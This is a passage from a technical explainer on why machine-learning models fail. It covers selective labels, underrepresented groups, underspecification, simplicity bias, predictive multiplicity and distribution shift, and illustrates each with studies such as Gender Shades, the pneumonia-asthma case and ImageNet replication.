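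Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of police stops in New York City from 2008 to 2013, where the outcome is whether a search found contraband. Here prejudice creates more labels for the disadvantaged group, because officers search its members on weaker grounds. The researchers discarded the results of some searches, as if the police had applied different standards to Black and white pedestrians. As the simulated prejudice against Black pedestrians grew, a rule trained on what searches found placed fewer of them in the riskier half, while a rule trained on the decision to search placed more of them there. The simulation assumes the same kind of prejudice as the theorem, so it doesn't establish that actual police prejudice works this way.

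Selective labels also make fairness hard to measure. Among the firm's employees, group B does better than group A, although applicants from both groups were equally able. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a system trained to equalise results among accepted people can learn to accept similar people from each group while leaving the difference in the whole population unchanged.

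Based on the firm's records alone, the share of B applicants who would do well could be anywhere from 18% (if all the rejected ones would have failed) to 98% (if they would all have succeeded). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what researchers can establish when a judge saw more than the record contains. For some loss functions, they can narrow the answer to a range. To get a single answer, they must assume that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded details. That assumption is false in the hiring example, because the managers relied on the interviews.

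### Too few examples of some groups

A group can also be rare in the data, so that its cases count for little in the average loss. Giving each group its own rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rule fitted to few examples is less reliable. If half the cases in a group have the label 1, an estimate of that share is typically off by about half a percentage point with 10,000 examples and by about five points with 100.

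The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which examined two benchmarks for face-analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. The study also tested commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. Their error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but only 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, according to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025).

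An unbalanced benchmark can hide a gap of this size. If darker-skinned women appeared in 5% of the test photographs, an error rate of 34.7% for them would add only 1.7 percentage points to the overall rate. The benchmark figures do not show what data the companies used for training, so they are only indirect evidence about the cause of the errors.

The *Gender Shades* figures are eight years old, and recent measurements mostly concern a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found large differences between groups in the rate of false matches, where a system mistakes two people for one. In one system, the false match rate was 2.5 times the median across groups for Indian faces and 0.3 times the median for white faces. Before rounding, the highest rate was 8.7 times the lowest.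 Black faces were at the median, so the gap in this system did not simply follow skin tone. Women had 2.5 times as many false matches as men.

The gap was smaller in seven openly available systems, where the highest group's rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest on ordinary photographs and 3.2 to 3.9 times on images of CCTV quality. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic disparities also persist in tests by the US standards agency NIST.

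Medical imaging has similar gaps. Wang and colleagues cite a melanoma detector that was as accurate as a dermatologist but had learned mainly from images of light skin, and they expect it to do worse on dark skin. Chest X-rays provide direct evidence that the choice of training examples matters. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, studied X-rays on which a standard model misses disease more often in Black patients and in patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They used a small sample to estimate how hard each group was to learn, then used the estimates to decide whose X-rays to add to the training data.

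Accuracy here means how often a model ranks a patient with a condition above one without it. Choosing the additional X-rays this way reduced the accuracy gap between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the condition.

For the health-cost data, the same method led to a different remedy, which was to change the label. Black and white patients in the high-risk group differed significantly when the label was total cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. More records of Black patients would have made the predictions of their costs more precise, but those costs would still have understated how ill they were.

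## When several rules fit the examples equally well

Even with a good label and plenty of examples from every group, a team may not know which relationship its model has learned. Several features of the input may predict the label, and the test score doesn't show which of them the model uses. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why a model with a good test score can fail in use. In a structural failure, the best rule for the training distribution has to use a misleading feature, so a sound rule would score worse. In underspecification, a sound rule would score just as well, but training doesn't favor it over a misleading one.

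Repeating the training can help distinguish structural failures from underspecification. A structural failure should appear in every run, while an underspecified model may fail after some runs but not others.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. One method, which produced readable if-then rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

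Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but people on the project thought the pattern of fewer deaths among pneumonia patients with asthma was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to lower their death rate.

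Suppose 6% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die if they stayed at home, and 11% of other patients die. The best-fitting rule gives asthma patients a 6% risk, which is correct as long as they keep receiving intensive care. If a hospital uses this score to decide whom to send home, it withdraws the care that kept their risk low. Caruana (2022) therefore describes such a model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

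The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset, given one patient who died and one who survived, the network ranked the patient who died as higher-risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a linear method that outputs probabilities. The team still chose logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but its weight for asthma was visible and easy to change. The team could also have repaired the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but it could not find out what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have rated them as low-risk and recommended sending them home.

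Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project and found the asthma pattern again. In their model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. The researchers suspected that these two patterns had the same cause as the asthma pattern but had not confirmed it.

### Surgical ink in photographs of skin

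Surgeons often mark the skin around a suspicious lesion with purple ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma classifier. The classifier was approved as a medical device in Europe and had learned from more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

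| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| With the ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The lesions were the same each time, so the ink is the likely cause of the rise from 17 false alarms to 58. The study suggests that ink was more common in the training images of melanomas than in those of harmless moles, though it did not test this directly.

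D'Amour and colleagues treat the ink as a case of structural failure. The doctor who marked a lesion may have known something the photograph doesn't show, such as how fast the lesion had grown. The ink would then add information about the diagnosis, and the most accurate rule for the training images would have to use it. In practice, the classifier is meant to help with the diagnosis, so it can't rely on a doctor having already made one. But if the lesion in the photograph showed everything the doctor knew, a rule that ignored the ink could have scored equally well, and the failure would be due to underspecification.

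### Three forecasts from the same early data

Underspecification is easiest to see in a model with two parameters. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of an epidemic, in which one parameter is the transmission rate and the other is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

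transmission rate − 1 / (days infectious)

Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two parameters separately. The settings below all give a growth rate of 0.2 per day.

| Days infectious | Transmission rate per day | Share of the population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.4% |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 30% |

All three settings fit the early counts, but the highest predicted peak is about 70 times the lowest. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early counts, the forecast depended on where gradient descent started, as in the example of the courier with two weights and one delivery. The early counts contain no further information about the peak, so better optimisation would not help, but medical data on how long patients stay infectious would.

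### Changing only the random seed

Nobody can list all the equally good settings of a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for them by experiment. They trained the same model many times on the same data and changed only small details, usually the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. They checked that the resulting models scored nearly the same on held-out examples. Then they gave every model a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to reveal a particular behaviour, such as distorted photographs, data from one group of patients, or sentences that differ in a single word.

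Underspecification shows up in a stress test as a large spread in scores between models that looked equivalent before the test. A low average score is not evidence of it, since every model may have the same weakness.

| Task and number of models | Held-out examples | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs, 50 models | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
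| The same task, 30 larger models | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Rating how similar two sentences are, 100 models | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the gender make-up of professions: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to, 100 models | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the gender make-up of professions: 0.26 to 0.51 |

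The accuracy of the 50 image models varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Their small differences in accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which would be most accurate on pixelated ones. The larger models had first learned from a much bigger image collection, which raised their accuracy but did not remove the problem.

The language tasks used versions of BERT, an early language model. One stress test compared how similar the model rated "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with how similar it rated "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". The researchers repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was strong for some versions and weak for others, although a developer would have had little reason to prefer one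 version based on ordinary test scores.

The medical results are more mixed. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera type did not easily explain the difference. Two of the versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but behaved quite differently on the new one. Versions of a skin-condition classifier also varied in accuracy on some skin types, but chance could explain most of this variation.

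Underspecification affects linear models as well as neural networks. Many genetic variants occur together so consistently that a linear model can use any one of them in place of the others. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from British data, each using a different selection of these variants. The predictors did about equally well on other British people, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. Ranking the predictors by accuracy in each group gave two rankings with a correlation of only 0.135.

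### Why networks prefer shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where the rule is meant to work. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs of birds in natural surroundings and cars in cities. A model can label most of them correctly from either the object or the background. If every training photograph fits this pattern, nothing in the data shows that the label refers to the object. A person has to supply that knowledge, and it varies by task. Colour may be a distraction in a photograph of a bird, but it helps to identify a traffic sign.

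When two features predict the label equally well, which one a network learns does not depend purely on chance. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half determined the label. Four standard image networks all learned to use only the digit. Replacing the vehicle with a random one had no effect on their predictions, while replacing the digit reduced their accuracy to that of a coin toss. The networks could recognise the vehicles, since one reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

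This tendency, called simplicity bias, is a form of inductive bias. To define "simple" precisely, Shah and colleagues also made artificial data in which each feature was a number. They measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature alone. The simplest feature needed one cut-off, while more complex features needed several because the labels alternated along the scale.

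Networks trained on one simple feature and 249 complex ones relied entirely on the simple one, although each feature alone was sufficient. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. After training, its weights on a simple feature are far larger than its weights on a complex one, which hardly change from their random starting values.

The preference can even reduce accuracy on ordinary held-out examples. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Networks trained on all the features relied on the simple one and got about 95% of held-out examples right. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

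Researchers designed these datasets to separate simple features from complex ones. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that they relied on such partly artificial data because they had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The experiments show that simplicity bias can be extreme, but they don't measure how often it is extreme in ordinary photographs or medical records.

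If the model learns the same shortcut in every run, retraining it with new seeds produces little variation, and the developer may wrongly conclude that only one rule fits the examples. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their method as a conservative test, which can find underspecification but can't rule it out.

### When more data helps and when it hurts

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an explanation of which feature a network will use. They compare training to sending someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible, when the recipient already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule, then sends whatever extra information is needed to recover each label from the rule's predictions. For N examples,

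total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label

The sender sends the rule's description once, but the number of bits needed for the labels grows with the dataset. A complicated rule therefore shortens the total message only if it saves enough bits per label, over enough examples, to make up for its longer description. Suppose photographs of animals come from several nature reserves, and the camera in each reserve leaves faint marks on the image that identify the reserve. Some species are more common in some reserves than in others.

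| Rule | Bits to describe it | Bits per label | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Animal's shape | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 | **3,000** | 21,000 |
| Shape and camera marks | 5,000 | 0.1 | 5,100 | 6,000 | **15,000** |

The selected rule uses background colour up to 3,000 examples, shape from there to 40,000, and shape with camera marks beyond that. More data therefore removes one shortcut, background colour, but eventually introduces another, camera marks. The rule includes camera marks because they do improve predictions in these reserves. They would be useless or misleading in a reserve with new cameras, so a team that wanted to use the rule elsewhere would be better off with fewer examples.

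If two rules need the same number of bits per label, the one with the shorter description needs fewer bits in total, however large N becomes. This fits the experiment with digits and vehicles, in which both halves of the image predicted the label. More images of the same kind would not push a network toward using the vehicle, but an image of a zero above a truck would.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits that networks had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. The colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable clue. In separate tests, a column of pixels contained one of many small patterns, which were highly predictive but took a lot of data to learn. To estimate how long a description each rule needed, the researchers trained networks on one feature at a time and measured how quickly they learned it. The researchers then predicted the dataset size at which a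 network with access to several features would switch from relying on one to relying on another.

Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was less reliable, and switched to the pixel patterns later when there were more of them. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicts, probably because a network can use two features at once. The method also only works if someone knows the competing features and can isolate each one, which is rarely possible with real data. The theory explains why a larger dataset can help in one case and hurt in another, but a hospital can't yet use it to find out which case applies to its own data.

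### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Differences between models can matter even when new cases come from the training distribution. The set of all rules in a family that are nearly as good as the best one is called the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. For a tolerance ε, it contains every rule f with

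R̂(f) ≤ R̂(best rule) + ε

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance depends on the application. Predictive multiplicity means that rules in this set give different answers for the same case. Two rules that give yes-or-no answers and are each 90% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0% of cases, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if their mistakes don't overlap.

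In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared networks in groups of 100 that differed only in random elements of training. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the networks were about 86% accurate on average, yet at least two of the near-best networks gave different answers for up to about half of the test images. On simpler pictures of clothing, where accuracy was about 93%, such disagreements typically occurred on less than 20% of test images. Even networks that agreed on an answer often appeared to base it on different parts of the input, although the methods for measuring this are imperfect.

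The consequences are more serious when the rules are used to judge people. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used the RisCanvi tool to estimate whether someone will return to prison after release, and its ratings inform parole decisions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases to build possible replacements. They obtained 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, then applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019.

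Two rules chosen at random gave the same person the same answer 91% of the time. But for about 30% of people, at least one of the 78 rules gave a different answer from the others. Both figures can be true because one differing rule is enough to put a person in the 30%. If 77 rules predict that someone won't reoffend and one predicts that they will, more than 97% of the possible pairs still give the same answer.

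Most of the conflicts concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off. The rules gave quite different weights to the same facts, but their mistakes largely overlapped. Agreement could have been much lower, since a theorem in the paper shows that 78 rules that are each wrong about 30% of people could agree as little as 57% of the time on average. Singh and Castillo suggest that they may have increased agreement by accepting only rules that had similar error rates across groups and never raised a person's score for progress in rehabilitation.

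If one model rejects a loan application that an equally accurate model would have approved, the applicant can reasonably ask why the lender used the first. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability". It also cites findings that disagreement between models is greatest near the cut-off and disproportionately affects minority groups. A lender can check for the problem without training a huge number of models. In experiments in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models disagreed nearly as much as a set of roughly 2 million, provided the small set reflected variation in both the training data and the models' parameters.

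### How far held-out accuracy can guide the choice

One reply to these findings is that developers can choose the model with the best test score, because held-out accuracy often tracks performance elsewhere. The results of D'Amour and colleagues partly support this. Their larger image models, which used a better method and more data, were about 10 points more accurate than the smaller ones on ordinary photographs and also did better on every stress test in the comparison. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the larger models scored 52.0% and the smaller ones 25.9%.

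Choosing among runs of the same method is harder. Among the 50 smaller models, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on ObjectNet was 0.22, and the uncertainty range included zero. Among the 30 larger ones, it was a moderate 0.47. Ordinary accuracy varied so little between runs that it was unlikely to be a good guide. A developer can use it to choose between two quite different systems, but has little reason to prefer one run over another because it scored a tenth of a percentage point higher.

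In a structural failure, the model with the better test score is the worse one to use. Removing asthma from the pneumonia model would make its predictions of recorded deaths slightly worse, so selecting by held-out accuracy would favour the dangerous version that keeps asthma. Teney and colleagues conclude that performance on the training distribution can't identify the best model for other conditions without further assumptions.

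### Averaging many models

Apicella and colleagues recommend combining the predictions of several good models, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. The result then depends less on chance. Suppose 60% of the models a training procedure could return would approve a certain loan. A lender that trains one model has a 60% chance of approving it. If the lender trains 101 models and takes a majority vote, the chance rises to about 98%, so another lender doing the same would almost certainly reach the same decision.

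Voting helps less when the models' predictions are almost evenly split. If 51% of possible models would approve the loan, a majority vote among 101 models drawn at random approves it only about 58% of the time. Apicella and colleagues advise treating cases with substantial disagreement as uncertain instead of reporting a single unqualified answer.

Singh and Castillo object that a combined model is harder to interpret, which matters when a prisoner wants to contest a score. They propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 rules assigns, on the principle that doubt should benefit the person whose liberty is at stake. This method wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not return to prison, compared with an average of 43.0% for the scoring rules their search started from. It also missed 31.1% of those who did return, up from 17.0%. Whether that trade-off is acceptable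 is a value judgment about how to weigh unnecessary detention against further crimes.

None of these policies corrects a mistake that all the models share. Shah and colleagues averaged networks trained independently on their artificial data, and the combined model still used none of the complex features. The if-then rules and logistic regression in the pneumonia project, and the readable model two decades later, all treated asthma as a sign of low risk, so a vote among the three would have repeated the mistake.

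## Distribution shift: when new cases differ from the examples

If a hospital sent asthma patients home because the pneumonia model rated them low-risk, more of them would die, and the relationship the model had learned would no longer hold. Such a change between training and use is a distribution shift. Some shifts do no harm, and simple arithmetic can correct others. The worst ones change the right answers, and the training data contains no sign of the change.

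### Covariate, label and concept shift

There are two ways to write the probability of meeting an input x together with a label y:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label for a given input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input for a given label. Researchers classify shifts by which of these terms change. Suppose a clinic has a rule that uses a patient's age and symptoms to estimate whether the patient has influenza.

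| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | A retirement home opens nearby. Patients are older, but flu is as likely as before for any given age and symptoms. |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | An epidemic makes flu more common, but it causes the same symptoms. |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | Nothing in particular | The clinic starts to record flu only when a laboratory confirms it, so the same symptoms lead to fewer positive labels. |

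Statisticians call an input a "covariate". According to *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, it is natural to assume covariate shift when the inputs cause the label, and label shift when the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

Label shift usually changes P(y | x) too. During a flu epidemic, for example, a cough is more likely to mean flu. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses "concept shift" for any change in P(y | x), so the two terms overlap. *Dive into Deep Learning* avoids this by reserving "concept shift" for changes in what the label means.

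Some shifts don't fit any of these descriptions well. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues) studies shifts in a hidden variable that affects both inputs and labels. Smoking could be such a variable if the clinic doesn't record it. Suppose 50% of smokers cough and 20% have a certain lung disease, while 10% of non-smokers cough and 2% have the disease. Suppose also that coughing and the disease are unrelated within each group. A rule learned at a clinic where half the patients smoke is then used at one where a tenth do.

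| | First clinic (50% smokers) | Second clinic (10% smokers) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 30% | 14% |
| Patients with the disease | 11% | 3.8% |
| Share of coughing patients who have the disease | 17% | 8.4% |
| Share of patients with the disease who cough | 46% | 31% |

All four terms of the equation have changed, so this is neither covariate shift nor label shift. It also isn't concept shift in the narrow sense, because the disease has the same definition at both clinics.

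*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a real startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had taken blood from patients and, because healthy older men were hard to recruit, from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift, but the relationship between age and the label also differed from that in a real clinic, where many of the older men would be healthy.

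### When the mix of patients changes

A covariate shift can raise a rule's error even though the rule does exactly as well as before on every kind of patient. Suppose a diagnostic rule is wrong for 5% of young patients and 30% of old ones. If old patients go from 10% of cases to 50%, the average error goes from

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

to

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

The clinic could have predicted the second figure from its original test records. Importance weights make each record count in proportion to how much more common its kind of input is among the new cases:

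weight of x = P(x) among new cases / P(x) among training cases

A young patient's record gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and an old patient's gets 0.5/0.1, which is 5. In a test set of 1,000 patients, the rule makes 45 errors on the 900 young patients and 30 on the 100 old ones. The weighted total is 45 × 0.56 + 30 × 5 = 175, an estimated error rate of 17.5%. This estimate requires no new labels, but it depends mostly on the 100 old patients. By a standard formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), the 1,000 weighted records give only about as much precision as 360 records from the new mix.

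With many input variables, nobody can count how common each combination is. Dive into Deep Learning describes how to estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell new records from training records, using equal numbers of each. The classifier's odds that a record is new become that record's weight. With 1,000 of each, there would be 500 new and 100 training records of old patients, so the odds that an old patient's record is new are 5 to 1, the same as the weight above. Some weights can become very large, so practitioners often cap them. If a kind of patient never appears in the training data, the weight is infinite and the method fails.

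The same weights can be used in training to make the rule fit old patients more closely. This helps mainly when the rule is too inflexible to fit both groups. With unlimited data, a fully flexible rule would already give the best prediction for each input, which covariate shift does not change.

### When the disease becomes rarer

Label shift affects how much a positive result means. Suppose developers train and evaluate a test on a sample in which half the people are ill. It detects 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity), so 90% of its positive results are right. A health service then uses it to screen a population in which 2% are ill. Out of 10,000 people:

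- 200 are ill, and 180 of them test positive.
- 9,800 are healthy, and 980 of them test positive.

Only 180 of the 1,160 positive results are right, which is about 15.5%. The sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

The correction multiplies the odds by the change in the overall odds of illness:

new odds = old odds × (new overall odds of illness / old overall odds of illness)

In the development sample, the odds of illness after a positive result were 9 to 1. The overall odds of illness fall from 1 to 2/98, or 1/49, so the odds after a positive result fall to 9/49, a probability of 9/58, again 15.5%. If the test gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, the same formula corrects each score. A person is then more likely to be ill than healthy only if the original score is above 0.98.

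The health service may not know how common the disease is, but it can often work this out from the unlabelled results. If a share s of people is ill, the share that tests positive is

0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

In the service, 11.6% of results are positive, which gives s = 0.02. Dive into Deep Learning gives the method for any number of categories. The method works if the classifier was reasonably accurate before the shift, no new categories have appeared, and the shift is a label shift. The last assumption can easily fail in screening. Ill people in the development sample may have come from hospitals and had advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The sensitivity of 90% would then be too high an estimate for people without symptoms.

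### When the relationship itself changes

Concept shift has no comparable formula, because the old labels don't show the new relationship. Developers usually collect new labels. When the change is gradual, they can continue training the existing model on recent examples instead of starting again.

Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, studied such a change using data from a gene-silencing experiment. Their models used the abundance of each RNA molecule in a cell to predict an indirect score of how strongly it responded. The researchers kept the scores fixed and changed only the cells or the day the abundance measurements came from. For a simple linear model, the rank correlation between predictions and scores was 0.44 on held-out molecules from the same cells on the same day. It was 0.40 when the model had been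 trained on a different type of cell, but 0.01 when it had been trained on day 2 and was tested on day 7. More flexible models also failed on day 7, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.14.

The score was the change from day 2 to day 7, so a high reading on day 2 would tend to lower it and a high reading on day 7 would tend to raise it. This could explain part of the collapse, but Shoeibi and colleagues report the same pattern after recomputing the scores another way.

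### The Ben-David bound

A theorem by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and his collaborators shows what would have to be true for a rule to keep working after a shift. As Zhao presents it, for any rule h in a family of yes-or-no rules,

error of h on new cases ≤ error of h on the training distribution + D + λ

D measures how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs, based on how often rules in the family disagree with each other. Each pair of rules has a rate of disagreement on the new inputs and another on the training inputs, and D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. (It is usually written as half of the HΔH-divergence.) λ is the lowest total error that any single rule in the family achieves, where the total is its error on the training distribution plus its error on the new one. It is large when no rule in the family does well on both.

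The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves λ. On new cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on new cases than on training cases. On training cases, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

The bound can be very loose. In the example of young and old patients, suppose the family contains every rule that uses only the age group, and the clinic's rule is the best of them for both groups. D is then 0.4, the change in the share of old patients, and λ is 0.075 + 0.175 = 0.25. The bound is 0.075 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.725, or 72.5%, while the real error is 17.5%. The theorem is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. A developer can estimate the first term from labelled training data and D from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ requires labels for new cases.

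Every method needs an assumption about λ or something similar. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical case in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats now count as dogs. D is zero, but a rule that was wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time. Because λ is 1, the bound is useless. Without new labels, a learner can't tell this situation from one in which nothing has changed.

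Zhao proves a similar result for inputs that never occur in training. Two possible worlds can agree on every training case but give opposite labels to these inputs. Any prediction for such an input is wrong in one of the two worlds, so if these inputs make up 20% of new cases, a rule's error is at least 10% in at least one world. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that even under covariate shift, where the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, guarantees are unachievable without either strong prior knowledge of the task or a prohibitively large training sample.

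### Remade ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

These theorems concern the worst case, and ordinary shifts are often milder. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could to avoid any shift. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and gave labellers the same instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new images.

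| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Chance could explain a difference of only about one percentage point. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the original ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 on CIFAR-10). This is evidence against overuse of the original test sets, which researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade, because overuse should have left recent models with little gain on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover almost exactly the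 original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the ImageNet drop to a measurement problem. To match the difficulty of old and new images, one can compare how often labellers agree that an image fits its label. With few labellers per image, some hard images get a high score by luck, so a new set that appears to match the old one is harder. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. The result is still a warning about test scores, because a careful team had introduced a shift of several points without noticing.

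### Accuracy before and after a shift

Miller, Taori and colleagues checked whether the pattern in the remade test sets holds more widely in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained over 3,000 models and compared accuracy on ordinary test cases with accuracy after various shifts. When they plotted one against the other on suitably scaled axes, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on the worst-performing region. Training for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

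They offer a simplified model of why this happens. Each class is a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds closer together and pushes them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction a linear rule uses, so the push barely matters. Moving the clouds closer together lowers every rule's accuracy by the same formula. If the distance between them shrinks by 30%, rules with accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% fall to about 72%, 82% and 95%, so the best rule is still the best. The argument fails if the shift depends on what the rules learned, as it does when an adversary chooses it.

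It also fails in some natural cases. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes WILDS as a collection of ten real-world datasets for testing shifts. One contains images of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently, and models are tested on a hospital absent from the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so random seeds can't fully explain it. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

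Models that are more accurate on the original data can do worse after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, which barely lowers its accuracy until a shift changes those features.

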